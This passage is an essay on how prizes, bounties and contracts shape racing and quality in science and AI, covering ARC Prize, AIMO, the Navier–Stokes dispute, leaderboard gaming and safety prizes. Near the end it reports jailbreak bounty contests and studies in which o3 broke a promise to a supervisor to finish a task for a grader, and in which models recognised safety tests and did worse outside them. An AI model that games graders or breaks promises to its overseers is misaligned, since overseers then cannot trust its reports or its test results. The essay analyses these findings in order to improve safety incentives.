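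Scoop protection led to larger samples in the simulation because scientists lost less by coming second. Higher start-up costs for each study had a similar effect because they reduced the gain from rushing through many small studies.

But scoop protection is "no panacea", Tiokhin says in Biocompare's *Scoop Protection Helps Ensure Reliability of Science*. It reduces the penalty for coming second, but a scientist whose career depends on the number of papers can still gain by producing many quick ones. In the simulation, large rewards for negative results also led to smaller samples, since a small study that finds nothing is quick to produce. A prize sponsor that pays for reports of failure could have the same problem unless it checks how thorough the failed attempts were.

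The simulation shows that scoop protection can work in principle, but it doesn't show how much scoop protection has changed what scientists do. Hill and Stein's data cannot show this either, because they end in 2018 at the latest, soon after the first of these announcements.

### The old rule against competing

Early in the field's history, structural biologists had stronger protection. A team that had grown crystals of a protein could announce it, and others would usually leave that team to solve the structure. Scientists raced to grow the crystals, which was the uncertain first step, and the winner could then take its time solving the structure. In Hill and Stein's model, this arrangement removes the loss of quality, because a second team adds nothing once the first has its crystals.

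The custom broke down as the field grew and fewer unsolved structures remained. A prize sponsor could enforce a similar rule by holding an open contest for the first step and then funding the winner to finish without rivals. This would suit a project whose later stages mainly need careful work. But if those stages could still fail, the sponsor would be relying on a single team.

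## Rewards for AI capability milestones

The structural biologists who hurried did so for credit that no sponsor had offered. AI developers compete for the same kind of credit, but they can also win cash in public contests or sign contracts that pay when a system reaches a stated level of ability. The leading companies have mostly ignored the prize money and pursued the same test scores outside the contests, where they don't have to publish their methods.

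### The rules of the ARC Prize

The researcher François Chollet devised the ARC-AGI tests, which consist of puzzles that a program has not seen before. In ARC-AGI-2, the program is given a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other, then apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, puts the program into small video games without instructions. A score of 100% means completing every level at least as efficiently as a human baseline.

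The ARC Prize foundation offered $2 million in its annual contest in 2026. To be paid, contestants must release their own code and methods under a licence that lets anyone use them, and any other code they rely on must be open source. Since 2025, they have also had to publish before learning their official scores, so a team cannot wait to see how well its method did before deciding whether to keep it secret.

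Entries run without internet access, so they cannot send puzzles to a company's model. They must also run on modest hardware. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that had four mid-range graphics processors for 12 hours in one track and a single larger one for nine hours in the other. It used an open model with 176 billion parameters, heavily compressed to fit.

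The table gives the terms of the two main tracks, from ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition*.

| Track | Prizes for rank or quality | Prize for reaching a target |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | $275,000 for the eight best scores, from $75,000 down to $15,000, and $275,000 for the best write-up | $150,000 for the first solution to score 85% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | $75,000 for the five best scores, and $75,000 for the best entries published by the end of June or September | $700,000 for the first agent to score 100% |

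An earlier version of ARC Prize's ARC-AGI-2 terms offered $425,000 for the top score and $50,000 for the second. The final terms cut the difference between the two from $375,000 to $25,000 and moved much of the money to write-ups, which judges scored on six criteria. A contestant could still win several prizes.

### What the 2026 contest produced

ARC Prize announced the results on 4 December 2026. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2 and shared the $150,000 bonus, although the published terms had promised it to the first. Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model, came first with 91.25%, compared with a winning score of 24% a year earlier. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%, which was too low to claim the $700,000 prize. Chen received about $450,000 of the nearly $1 million paid out.

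Tufa Labs had also won the first milestone prize in June, according to ARC Prize, so its rivals had four months to use its published code and still finished behind it. The winners of the 2023 Vesuvius grand prize had a similar experience. Publishing in June was a reasonable bet for the money at stake, because the milestone paid $25,000, the same as the difference between first and second place in the final ranking. A team that thought it could reach 100% had more to lose. Publishing would have lowered its expected winnings if doing so cut its chance at the $700,000 by more than 3.6 percentage points.

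There is little sign that haste did harm in this contest. A puzzle program that fails hurts nobody, and the hidden puzzles expose poorly tested entries.

### Companies that pursue the score outside the rules

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, but OpenAI could not collect the $700,000 prize. To qualify, OpenAI would have had to give away a system it sells and make it run offline on the contest's hardware. ARC Prize tests such models separately and publishes the results on its own leaderboard. The earlier GPT-6 Astra's best run cost about $26,000 in one test setup and $19,000 in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, while the winning contest entry in 2025 cost 20 cents a puzzle.

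The contest has influenced companies without paying them. ARC Prize (2024) reported that at least seven well-funded start-ups had changed their priorities to work on the puzzles, and that it had heard of internal efforts at several large laboratories. ARC Prize benefits from appearing influential, but the companies' own announcements confirm that they care about the score.

The chip-maker Nvidia is a partial exception. Its staff won the 2025 ARC contest as team NVARC and earned $25,000, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Nvidia sells hardware to people who run AI models, so a free model can bring it customers, whereas a company that sells access to its own model would lose customers by giving it away.

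Outside the contest, people have argued about test conditions. In the standard setup, a model can carry forward only the notes it saves. A second setup, the provider adapter, preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long histories.

| Model | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
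| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | No score reported |

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued in July that the official setup understated its models' abilities by discarding their reasoning. The objection is fair because paying customers can use those settings. But when OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in September, it highlighted the 99.9% figure, as EconoTimes reported in October 2026. Which company leads depends on the setup, so each has a reason to advertise results from the setup that suits it.

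A team can also raise its average score by keeping the better of two attempts, even if the second model is no better than the first. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran one model on the published games, reran any game that scored below 80 with another model or setting, and kept the higher result. They disclosed this method. ARC Prize had not verified the scores.

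*ARC Prize 2025* raised the further problem that models may have learned the test's format in training. When Google's Gemini 3 worked on puzzles that the testers had written as plain numbers, its reasoning mentioned the correct ARC colours for those numbers. This does not prove Google trained the model to pass the test, since the puzzles are widely available online, but it makes a high score weaker evidence that a model can handle something new.

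### The AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize

The trading firm XTX Markets launched a $10 million prize fund in November 2023 for open AI models that can do mathematics. AIMO Prize, which runs the fund, offers $5 million for the first model that performs at the level of an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medal in an approved contest. The Olympiad is an annual competition for school students.

In the first of the smaller contests leading up to its main prize, the AIMO Prize divided $253,952 among the top five teams and promised the rest of a $1.048 million pool to the first team to solve 47 of 50 problems on both the public and the hidden test. Unclaimed money rolled over to the next year. Winners had to publish their code, methods, data and model parameters, more than either Netflix or the ARC Prize required.

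By the third contest, the reward for 47 correct answers had doubled to $1,589,248, with about $270,000 for first place, according to a post on a forum for users of the proof checker Lean (Deleted User 968128, 2025, *Kaggle, 38/50 already via open models, $2M prize fund*). The post also reported that limits on computing kept contestants to models of roughly 120 billion parameters. A team from Nvidia had won the second contest and gave its $262,144 to charity, according to NVIDIA's *Math Test?*, so the money was evidently not why the company let its staff compete.

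In July 2025 two leading companies, Google and OpenAI, announced that their models had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (South China Morning Post, *Google and OpenAI’s AI models win milestone gold at International Mathematical Olympiad*). Neither company had entered an approved AIMO contest or published its model, so neither could claim the $5 million prize.

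OpenAI and Google announced their results two days apart, and a dispute followed over whether OpenAI had announced too soon. OpenAI published on the day of the closing ceremony, with marks from former medallists it had recruited, while Google waited for the Olympiad's own markers. Google's AI chief, Demis Hassabis, said the organisers had asked companies to wait until experts had verified the results and the students had received their applause. OpenAI replied that an organiser had asked it only to wait until the ceremony was over. The companies were competing to be first in the news, though no prize money depended on the order.

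AIMO contests have mostly scored only the final answer, which a model can get right through faulty reasoning. Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) report in *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* that more than 4,000 teams entered the third contest. They found that changing a problem's numbers or wording could systematically mislead strong models, including some from outside the contest. They proposed a new contest in which entrants examine the internal workings of a model that has answered correctly and predict whether it will still do so after such changes. In an early trial, two simple methods predicted this correctly 58% and 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

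In June 2026 the AIMO Prize launched a contest in which experts mark full proofs of six Olympiad-style problems, so a lucky answer is not enough (AIMO Prize, 2026). But the contest allows only three families of fully published models, which takes it even further from the systems that the leading companies sell.

### The Navier–Stokes dispute

Mathematicians give credit for a theorem to whoever proves it first, much as structural biologists do for solving a protein's structure. Since 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute has also offered $1 million for solving each of the seven Millennium Prize problems. One is to determine whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, always have smooth solutions or can "blow up" and produce infinite speeds.

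On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that solutions to the equations of fluid motion can blow up when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Live Science reported that month in *Why would you ruin your career?* that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, and a computer checked it.

The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on the problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. Buckmaster says that OpenAI adopted their method after hearing about the unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen it. Buckmaster had also used OpenAI's coding tool during the previous two months, but the company says his prompts could not have influenced its model. In *OpenAI Is Close To Solving Another Millennium Prize Math Problem*, Palazzolo summarized the complaint as being that OpenAI had tried to upstage the mathematicians.

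The public evidence does not settle who is right. Even if OpenAI never saw the method, it could have hurried because it heard that a rival was close to a proof, so a denial of having seen the work does not rule out racing. The dispute also gives mathematicians a new reason for secrecy, because the tools they use may belong to a competitor.

Like the two crews that flew to Europe after Lindbergh, Buckmaster and Alpöge kept going after someone else had made the headlines, and they could still be first to a different result. On 20 November they released a proof that the equations can blow up with no outside force, as Terence Tao described on his blog that month. With Matei Coiculescu, they proved the same for the related Euler equations. They used AI heavily, and a computer can check both proofs.

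### Who could collect the million dollars

The Clay Institute's rules, revised in 2018, delay payment of its prize. A solution must first appear in a publication that the Institute accepts as qualifying. The Institute's advisers consider an award only after at least two more years have passed and mathematicians have generally accepted the result. For a proof first released in September 2026, they could consider an award in late 2028 at the earliest, and posting the proof on a company's website does not necessarily begin the two-year wait.

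Under Charles Fefferman's official statement of the problem, a blow-up with a smooth outside force counts as a solution. OpenAI's theorem therefore answers the question the Institute asked, even though many mathematicians cared more about the case without a force. The November theorem also qualifies, because the force may be zero.

Under the prize rules, the Institute must consider whether a solution depends crucially on insights published earlier. It may name the earlier author in the citation or include them in the award. It can also split a prize, or make no award if it cannot decide who deserves one. Buckmaster's claim concerns work he had not published, so the provision on published insights would not clearly protect him even if his account is correct. A researcher who fears losing credit is safer publishing a partial result early, but a rival can then use it.

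The only Millennium Prize awarded before 2026 went to Grigori Perelman for proving the Poincaré conjecture. He turned down the million dollars in 2010, partly because he thought Richard Hamilton, whose earlier work he had built on, deserved as much credit.

The two-year waiting period makes the prize money depend on the quality of the proof. Other mathematicians would probably find a serious error in that time, so a rushed and faulty proof would win no money. But no rule delays the prestige, which comes on the day the proof is announced.

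### A theorem with no purse

The $1 million prize is very unlikely to have been OpenAI's main motive. If all 10,000 agents worked for the full 88 hours, the prize comes to about $1.14 per agent-hour. That may not cover the cost of the computing, and the payment is uncertain and years away.

A second episode separates the effects of money and prestige more clearly. VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem, is the claim that one quantity calculated from a square table of numbers, the permanent, needs far more additions and multiplications than another, the determinant, which needs only a manageable number. The question had been open since the late 1970s, and the Clay Institute offers no prize for it. According to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, Anthropic released a proof written by AI on 23 November 2026, and OpenAI released another the same day.

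It is unlikely to be a coincidence that OpenAI and Anthropic published proofs of such an old conjecture on the same day. OpenAI may have had its proof ready, or nearly ready, and published it when Anthropic's appeared to share the credit. Neither release shows that anyone skipped a check, but we would expect this timing if the two companies were watching each other, and there was no prize money to explain it.

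Both proofs came with versions for Lean, a program that verifies each logical step. A mathematician who publishes a machine-checked proof early has still proved the theorem, whereas a biologist who stops work early deposits a worse structure, which other teams may need years to replace. With a machine-checked proof, haste can only damage what Lean does not check, such as whether the formal statement matches the original question, whether a person can follow the argument, and whether the paper credits earlier work (the issue in the Navier–Stokes quarrel).

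Most mathematics does not come with such a guarantee, and companies can now produce more of it than people can read. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written papers at once, as Palazzolo reported in *How OpenAI Beat Math*. Three had been withdrawn by the middle of the month, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026). That low rate reflects only the problems found within days. OpenAI, Anthropic and the Simons Foundation have committed $15 million to pay mathematicians to evaluate such work. When a company gains by publishing quickly, much of the checking is left to other people, and this fund pays for some of it.

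### The OpenAI–Microsoft clause on AGI

The best-known contract tied to AI capability would have released OpenAI from obligations, rather than paid it, if it had developed artificial general intelligence (AGI). Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019 and received rights to its technology, except for AGI. By OpenAI's definition, an AGI system works largely on its own and does better than people at "most economically valuable work".

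| Terms | Who decides that AGI exists | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Original clause | OpenAI's board | Microsoft has no rights to the AGI system |
| 2023 revision, as The Information reported in December 2024 | OpenAI, with a financial test of about $100 billion in profits | Microsoft loses access to later technology |
| October 2025 | An independent panel of experts must verify OpenAI's declaration | OpenAI stops sharing revenue with Microsoft, which also loses access to confidential research methods but keeps its rights to models and products until 2032 |
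| April 2026 | Nobody needs to decide for the payments to continue | OpenAI shares revenue until 2030 whatever its technology achieves, up to a fixed total |

Under the original clause, OpenAI both tried to reach the milestone and judged whether it had. OpenAI would have gained by declaring AGI early, and Microsoft by denying it. The definition left plenty of room for argument because "most economically valuable work" has no agreed test. The profit test was easier to verify, but it measured sales more than ability. A company could make no profit from a very capable system, or earn $100 billion from a limited one.

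The expert panel announced in October 2025 dealt with the conflict of interest, but the companies did not name its members at the time or give it a more exact definition of AGI to apply. The new terms also gave Microsoft access to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. Verification before 2030 would therefore have let OpenAI keep its methods from its largest corporate investor sooner.

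In April 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI removed most of the terms that depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. Microsoft's licence still runs until 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and the revenue payments no longer depend on progress towards AGI. OpenAI therefore lost its clearest contractual reason to declare AGI prematurely. There is no good evidence that the AGI clause ever made OpenAI's engineers work faster or skip tests. It mainly gave each side leverage in negotiations, and the other rewards for reaching AGI would have been far larger.

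### Other contracts with conditions

Several large AI agreements of 2025 and 2026 pay in stages, but few of the stages depend on what a system can do.

| Agreement | Conditional reward | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| AMD and OpenAI, October 2025 | Warrants for up to 160 million AMD shares | OpenAI installs up to six gigawatts of AMD's chips, and AMD's share price reaches set levels |
| Tesla and Elon Musk, November 2025 | Twelve blocks of Tesla shares | Each block needs a market-value target and an operating target, such as one million robotaxis in service |
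| Amazon and OpenAI, February 2026 | $35 billion of a $50 billion investment | The Information reported that a stock-market listing or the achievement of AGI would satisfy it |
| Amazon and Anthropic, April 2026 | Up to $20 billion of a $25 billion investment | Commercial milestones |

Investors seem to prefer conditions that an accountant can verify, such as chips, sales and share listings, which are harder to dispute than intelligence. Even Amazon's agreement with OpenAI reportedly allowed either AGI or a share listing to release the money, and a listing is more predictable.

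Musk's award comes closest to paying for a capability, because a million robotaxis in service would require cars that drive themselves reliably. But it rewards deployment at scale, which could encourage a company to put cars on the road too soon. The market-value target discourages this, since a series of fatal crashes would probably lower Tesla's share price. However, that deterrent depends on what investors know, and a driverless car can injure people long before the share price falls.

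### Selective entry to a public ranking

Companies also compete for places on public rankings that offer no prize. The best known in 2025 was Chatbot Arena, run by LMArena. A visitor typed a question, saw answers from two unnamed models and voted for the better one. LMArena turned the votes into a score for each model.

Singh, Nan and colleagues examined about two million of these comparisons in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). They found that LMArena let a few companies test many private versions of a model and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 versions in the months before it released Llama 4. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open models together received about 30%. A company can use such data to learn what voters like.

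Private testing raises scores even if none of the versions is better than the others. If 27 equally good versions each receive a score with a random error, typically about 10 points, the highest score will on average be about 20 points too high. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one of their own models, and the copies scored 17 points apart.

LMArena replied that its policy on private tests had been public for a year and that any company could submit as many versions as it wanted. It disputed some of the data and the size of the effect, partly because a released model keeps collecting votes, which should correct a lucky start. This addresses the objection about random error fairly well, but not the objection that a company can use repeated tests to find the style voters prefer. LMArena agreed to change how it chose models for comparison, but refused to publish the scores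 of unreleased versions, saying it made no sense to rank models the public could not use.

Llama 4's rank on the LMArena leaderboard depended heavily on the version tested. In April 2025, Meta advertised second place for an experimental version it had tuned for conversation. The version it released to the public later ranked 32nd. LMArena said Meta should have made the difference clearer, and it tightened its own policies.

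LMArena has since become a company, renamed itself Arena and begun selling evaluation services to AI developers, so it now earns money from developers whose models it ranks. The Board of Longitude also had a conflict of interest, but its members did not sell services to Harrison.

### How small the purses are

The cash prizes are tiny compared with what the leading companies earn. Fortune reported from a securities filing that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, the company takes in the Clay Institute's $1 million in about eight minutes, the 2026 ARC purse in 16 minutes and the entire AIMO fund in under an hour and a half. On 19 November, its first day of trading, investors valued it at roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press. A 0.01% rise in that value is worth $175 million, more than 80 times the ARC purse.

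These totals overstate the payoff gap, which is how much more a company gains by reaching a milestone first and is what matters for racing. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sell capable models, and a company that reaches a milestone second keeps most of its customers. Anthropic also made an operating loss in the same quarter, so revenue overstates what there is to win. Nobody has measured the gap, but if a record score moved even 1% of Anthropic's quarterly revenue from one company to another, that would be $170 million in revenue, more than 240 times the unclaimed ARC-AGI-3 prize.

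Splitting $2 million in prize money more evenly would hardly slow a company of that size, but it can matter a lot to a contestant like Chen, for whom $450,000 may be most of the reward.

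## Rewards for AI safety milestones

A company can sell a more capable model, but customers rarely pay extra for evidence that a model is safe. Prize money might therefore influence safety research more than capabilities research, because safety research earns less from other sources. Sponsors have offered prizes for safety work since 2017, mostly in small amounts. They have had more trouble deciding which work deserves to win than stopping contestants from rushing.

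### Early prizes for alignment research

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. *Announcing the AI Alignment Prize* (Mowshowitz and Slepnev, 2017) offered $5,000 for new ideas about alignment, to be split among one to five winners. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano supplied the money and made the final choice of winners. Entrants had to publish their work online, so late entrants could build on earlier entries. A commenter warned that this rewarded waiting, though the organisers also offered feedback on early entries, which was a reason to post sooner.

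| Round | Entries | Awards | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| November–December 2017 | Over 40 | 6 | $15,000 |
| January–April 2018 | 37 | 5 | $15,000 |
| April–June 2018 | 12 | 2 | $10,000 |
| July–December 2018 | 10 | 4 | $20,000 |

*Announcement AI alignment prize round 4 winners* reported that the organisers were ending the prize after the fourth round because participation kept falling. One organiser wrote that nobody would do good safety work just for a chance at $5,000. Several readers complained that the money went to established researchers for work they would have done anyway. But the third-round winner, Vanessa Kosoy, thought that without the prize she would probably have written her essay much later or not at all.

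In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit unrelated to the ARC Prize, offered larger sums for a narrower problem. For example, an AI might predict what a security camera will show while a thief steals a diamond and feeds the camera a fake picture. The AI's internal calculations may register the theft even though its answers match what a person watching the screen would believe. ARC wanted a training method that would make the AI report the theft.

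ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered at least $5,000 for a method that survived every counterexample ARC had already published, and up to $50,000 for an especially promising one. ARC could also publish an entrant's idea, with credit, together with a new counterexample that later entrants had to overcome. Contestants could therefore learn from one another's failures, whereas the Netflix Prize and the Vesuvius Challenge did not require contestants to reveal theirs.

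ARC received 197 proposals and paid $274,000, in 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000. Most proposals explored approaches that ARC had already considered, and they overlapped more than it had expected. ARC admitted to "many fuzzy judgment calls" and slightly inconsistent standards between the two halves of the contest. It did enforce a clear rule on conflicts of interest. According to ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, a board member submitted proposals worth $15,000 but could not receive the money.

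### Prizes for safety tests

Other sponsors paid people to find problems or build tests. The Inverse Scaling Prize of 2022 offered up to $250,000 for tasks on which larger language models did worse than smaller ones. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) reports that 11 of the 99 submissions won, each receiving a third prize of $5,000. The organisers awarded no second prizes and did not award the $100,000 grand prize. They explained in *Inverse Scaling Prize second round winners* that they had not found a problem robust and important enough to justify the grand prize.

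Some of the winning results soon went out of date. One winning task tested whether models could judge if a bet had been sensible given the odds, whatever its outcome. Larger models had done worse than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the trend within months of the contest's end. A sponsor may therefore pay for a warning about today's models that doesn't apply to the next ones.

SafeBench, a contest for tests of AI safety, drew nearly 100 entries. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53*, three winners received $50,000 each and five received $20,000 each. The judges considered how clearly each test assessed safety, how much good would come from progress on it, and how easy it was to run. One winner, Cybench, measures hacking ability, and Anthropic and the British and American government institutes have used it on leading models.

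SafeBench required contestants to publish their code and data by default, but its organisers reviewed tests of dangerous capabilities case by case, according to the Center for AI Safety's *$250K in Prizes*. Publication lets other researchers check a test, but it also lets developers train their models on it. SafeBench paid its winners once, so they earned nothing extra for keeping a test useful after developers had seen it.

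### Bounties for breaking safeguards

AI companies also pay outsiders to find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. Anthropic's first large test, in 2024, used ten forbidden questions about weapons. VentureBeat's *Anthropic claims new AI security method blocks 95% of jailbreaks* reports a reward of $15,000. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on the test, and nobody found one jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten questions.

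In February 2025 Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with one universal jailbreak. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports 339 participants. Within eight days four teams had earned a total of $55,000, almost twice the combined value of the two advertised prizes, and one had used a universal jailbreak. Anthropic had changed the system since 2024 to refuse fewer harmless requests, so the results of the two contests are not directly comparable. But the second contest shows that a sponsor can conclude little when a small bounty goes unclaimed.

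OpenAI also began by paying only the first to succeed. Its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for one prompt that would get the model to answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers. *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) doubled the reward to $50,000 and made the programme permanent and private.

Paying only the first person to succeed is less dangerous in a contest to find flaws in AI systems than in a race to fly across an ocean, because a hurried attacker endangers nobody. But it gives someone who finds a second, different flaw less reason to report it. Gray Swan spread the money more widely in a contest held with the UK's AI Security Institute. Five people tied with 924 successful attacks each and were ranked by speed. Their prizes for rank fell gradually from $2,000 to $1,000. The person in fourth place earned the most overall, $9,262, because the contest had other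 prizes.

Participants in OpenAI's bounty must sign a non-disclosure agreement. This secrecy protects the public, because publishing a working jailbreak for biological weapons is dangerous, but it also lets the company decide what the public learns about its failures. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes a bounty on safeguards the company had not yet deployed. Testing at that stage is more useful because the company can fix flaws before they affect anyone.

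### Grants and rewards after the fact

Governments and large funders have mostly chosen push funding. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* describes an international fund, led by the institute, that awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and researchers could also get computing time and expert advice. The first-round total was roughly 50 times what the Alignment Prize, ARC's contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize and SafeBench paid out combined.

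Grants suit work that needs expensive computing before it produces anything. A researcher without savings cannot spend a year on an experiment in the hope of a prize.

Harms tried a third approach, paying for research that was already finished (*Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work*, 2026). Corrigibility is an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. Harms gave out $27,000 in July and $48,000 in September, and planned to give more than $60,000 in December. These began as recognition prizes, but if researchers come to expect them every year, they will work as inducement prizes without a stated goal. Having no stated goal avoids paying for a badly chosen target, but researchers have to guess what one fund manager will like.

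### The large prizes proposed in 2026

Several writers argued in 2026 that there would soon be too few grantmakers to award the available safety funding. Anthropic's seven co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and one funder's technical safety team had three people reviewing more than $140 million in grants in 2025. A prize lets a sponsor pay for a result without first choosing who will produce it.

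In July, Delaney made the most specific case for such prizes in *AI safety prizes*. Delaney favoured prizes for verifying how computer chips are used, because engineers can describe the desired product in technical detail. A sponsor could promise to buy a set number of devices that let a data centre run finished AI models but not train new ones. Delaney thought that some problems in controlling or interpreting AI might also suit prizes, but was pessimistic about writing a technical standard for alignment itself. A panel could award billions of dollars for "solving alignment", but progress will probably come in many small steps, which a single final prize would reward poorly.

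Delaney worried most that contestants would satisfy the wording of a large prize without doing what the sponsor wanted. Even a well-written prize could draw people away from more important work. Prizes also discourage researchers from sharing early results and failures. Delaney's remedy was to pay contestants who share partial results, or even promising failures.

One of Delaney's financial arguments is weaker. Delaney argues that a sponsor whose investments are growing quickly can wait and pay a much larger prize later, but a commenter pointed out that contestants can invest too. If everyone can double their money in a year, a prize of £2 million next year is worth no more to a contestant than £1 million today. The delay helps only if the sponsor expects better returns than the contestants do. Another reader, replying to the forum copy of *AI safety prizes*, argued that recruiting entrants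 and giving them quick feedback matter more than a large prize.

Other proposals were more ambitious. One, from May, would commit billions of dollars and let investors finance contestants for a share of the winnings. Experts would first spend a few million dollars choosing goals and estimating what each was worth. Its author expected the new entrants to care about whatever the sponsor specified and not about safety as such, so a poor specification would misdirect the whole new industry. A June proposal called for a safety prize of over $100 million, smaller bounties of $50,000 to $500,000, and an advance market commitment (AMC) for products such as auditing tools. It gave less detail on how to prove that such a tool worked.

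### Why safety is hard to test

A prize for safe behaviour needs a test, and developers can train a model to pass it. In July 2026 Apollo Research and OpenAI published a study of whether models work towards what their developers want or towards what earns a high score. They trained one copy of OpenAI's o3 model on documents stating that the company's leaders valued honesty but the automatic grader rewarded finished tasks. They trained a second copy on documents with these preferences reversed.

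Each copy then promised a supervisor not to edit a file it had to edit to finish its task. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time when the grader supposedly rewarded finished tasks, and 9% when it supposedly rewarded honesty, according to 钛媒体's *当AI学会“看人下菜碟”* (2026). A prize for a high safety score could reward the same tendency, because a model that pursues the score will look safe as long as the test rewards what the sponsor wants.

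Models also recognise tests. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

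Awareness of being tested doesn't always improve a model's score. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar real work, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct purpose raised its score, and telling it a false purpose lowered it. A sponsor therefore can't correct for awareness by subtracting a fixed amount from every score, and a developer that works out a test's purpose has an incentive to teach it to its model.

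Repeated attempts make an unsafe model more likely to win. As a hypothetical example, suppose a prize goes to any model that behaves safely in 100 test scenarios, and one model has an independent 2% chance of misbehaving in each. That model has a 13% chance of passing by luck. If its developer can privately submit ten equally flawed versions, the chance that at least one passes rises to 76%. Private testing gave companies the same advantage on Chatbot Arena, but here the prize would certify an unsafe model.

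A physical device is easier to test, because engineers can try to defeat it and measure what happens. But a device can be built to behave differently during a test, too. Volkswagen programmed millions of diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and run more cleanly during it, which American regulators exposed in 2015. A sponsor should therefore test devices in ordinary use as well as in a laboratory.

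### Rewarding safe developers or punishing unsafe ones

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) models developers racing in pairs. A developer that neglects safety works faster but may suffer a disaster that wipes out its gains. Developers that do badly copy the choices of those that do well.

The problem appears in a simplified version where unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work and ends in disaster half the time. The prize is worth 1, and each developer's earnings are measured per unit of time.

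| | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Safe developer earns | 0.50 | 0 |
| Unsafe developer earns | 0.75 | 0.375 |

Two safe developers earn 0.50 each and two unsafe ones only 0.375, so both would be better off if both were safe. But a developer earns more by being unsafe, whether its rival is safe or unsafe, so unsafe work spreads. At this speed, this conflict arises when the chance of disaster is between 33% and 78%. Above 78%, unsafe work is usually too risky to spread. Below 33%, the developers are better off taking the risk, although the model does not count harm to anyone else.

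In the full model, a punishment slows unsafe developers and a reward speeds up safe ones. Han and colleagues found that punishment can work when the risk is high enough to cause the conflict, but suppresses useful innovation when the risk is low. Rewards avoided this problem in several of the situations they studied. This gives regulators some reason to prefer rewards when they don't know how dangerous a technology is.

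The reward changes the outcome only if it is large enough for the safe developer to catch up with its unsafe rival. If it raises the safe developer's speed from 1 to 1.2 in the simplified example, the rival still finishes first and the safe developer earns nothing against it. No safety prize so far is large enough to close that gap for a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The model also assumes that someone can tell which developers are safe.

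### Paying the evaluators

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both eyes open*, studied how a government should pay the private firms that check AI companies. They found that paying an evaluator for each unsafe company it catches can fail, because companies behave safely when they face a thorough evaluator, and the evaluator then earns nothing.

They recommended paying evaluators every time unless the government finds that the evaluators missed unsafe behaviour they should have detected. In this example, with invented figures, thorough testing costs an evaluator 2, and companies misbehave only when the evaluator is careless. The government discovers half of the cases the evaluator misses.

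| Payment rule | Thorough evaluator | Careless evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| 10 for each unsafe company caught | −2 | 0 |
| 10 every time, but nothing after a discovered miss | 8 | 5 |

The second rule favours thorough evaluators, whereas the first drives them out of business. But it works only if the government discovers more than a fifth of the failures that evaluators miss. Otherwise, a careless evaluator loses less in withheld fees than it saves on testing. The rule is also less effective if companies become safe regardless of who checks them, because careless evaluators then have no failures to miss. The government therefore needs some way of finding failures itself, such as checking a sample of companies a second time.

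This result is a reason not to rely on bounties alone to pay for routine inspections. It doesn't count against bounties for outsiders who find jailbreaks, because they attack a fixed system, and a company that repairs a flaw doesn't need the person who found it to keep watching.

### Promises and dates with no reward attached

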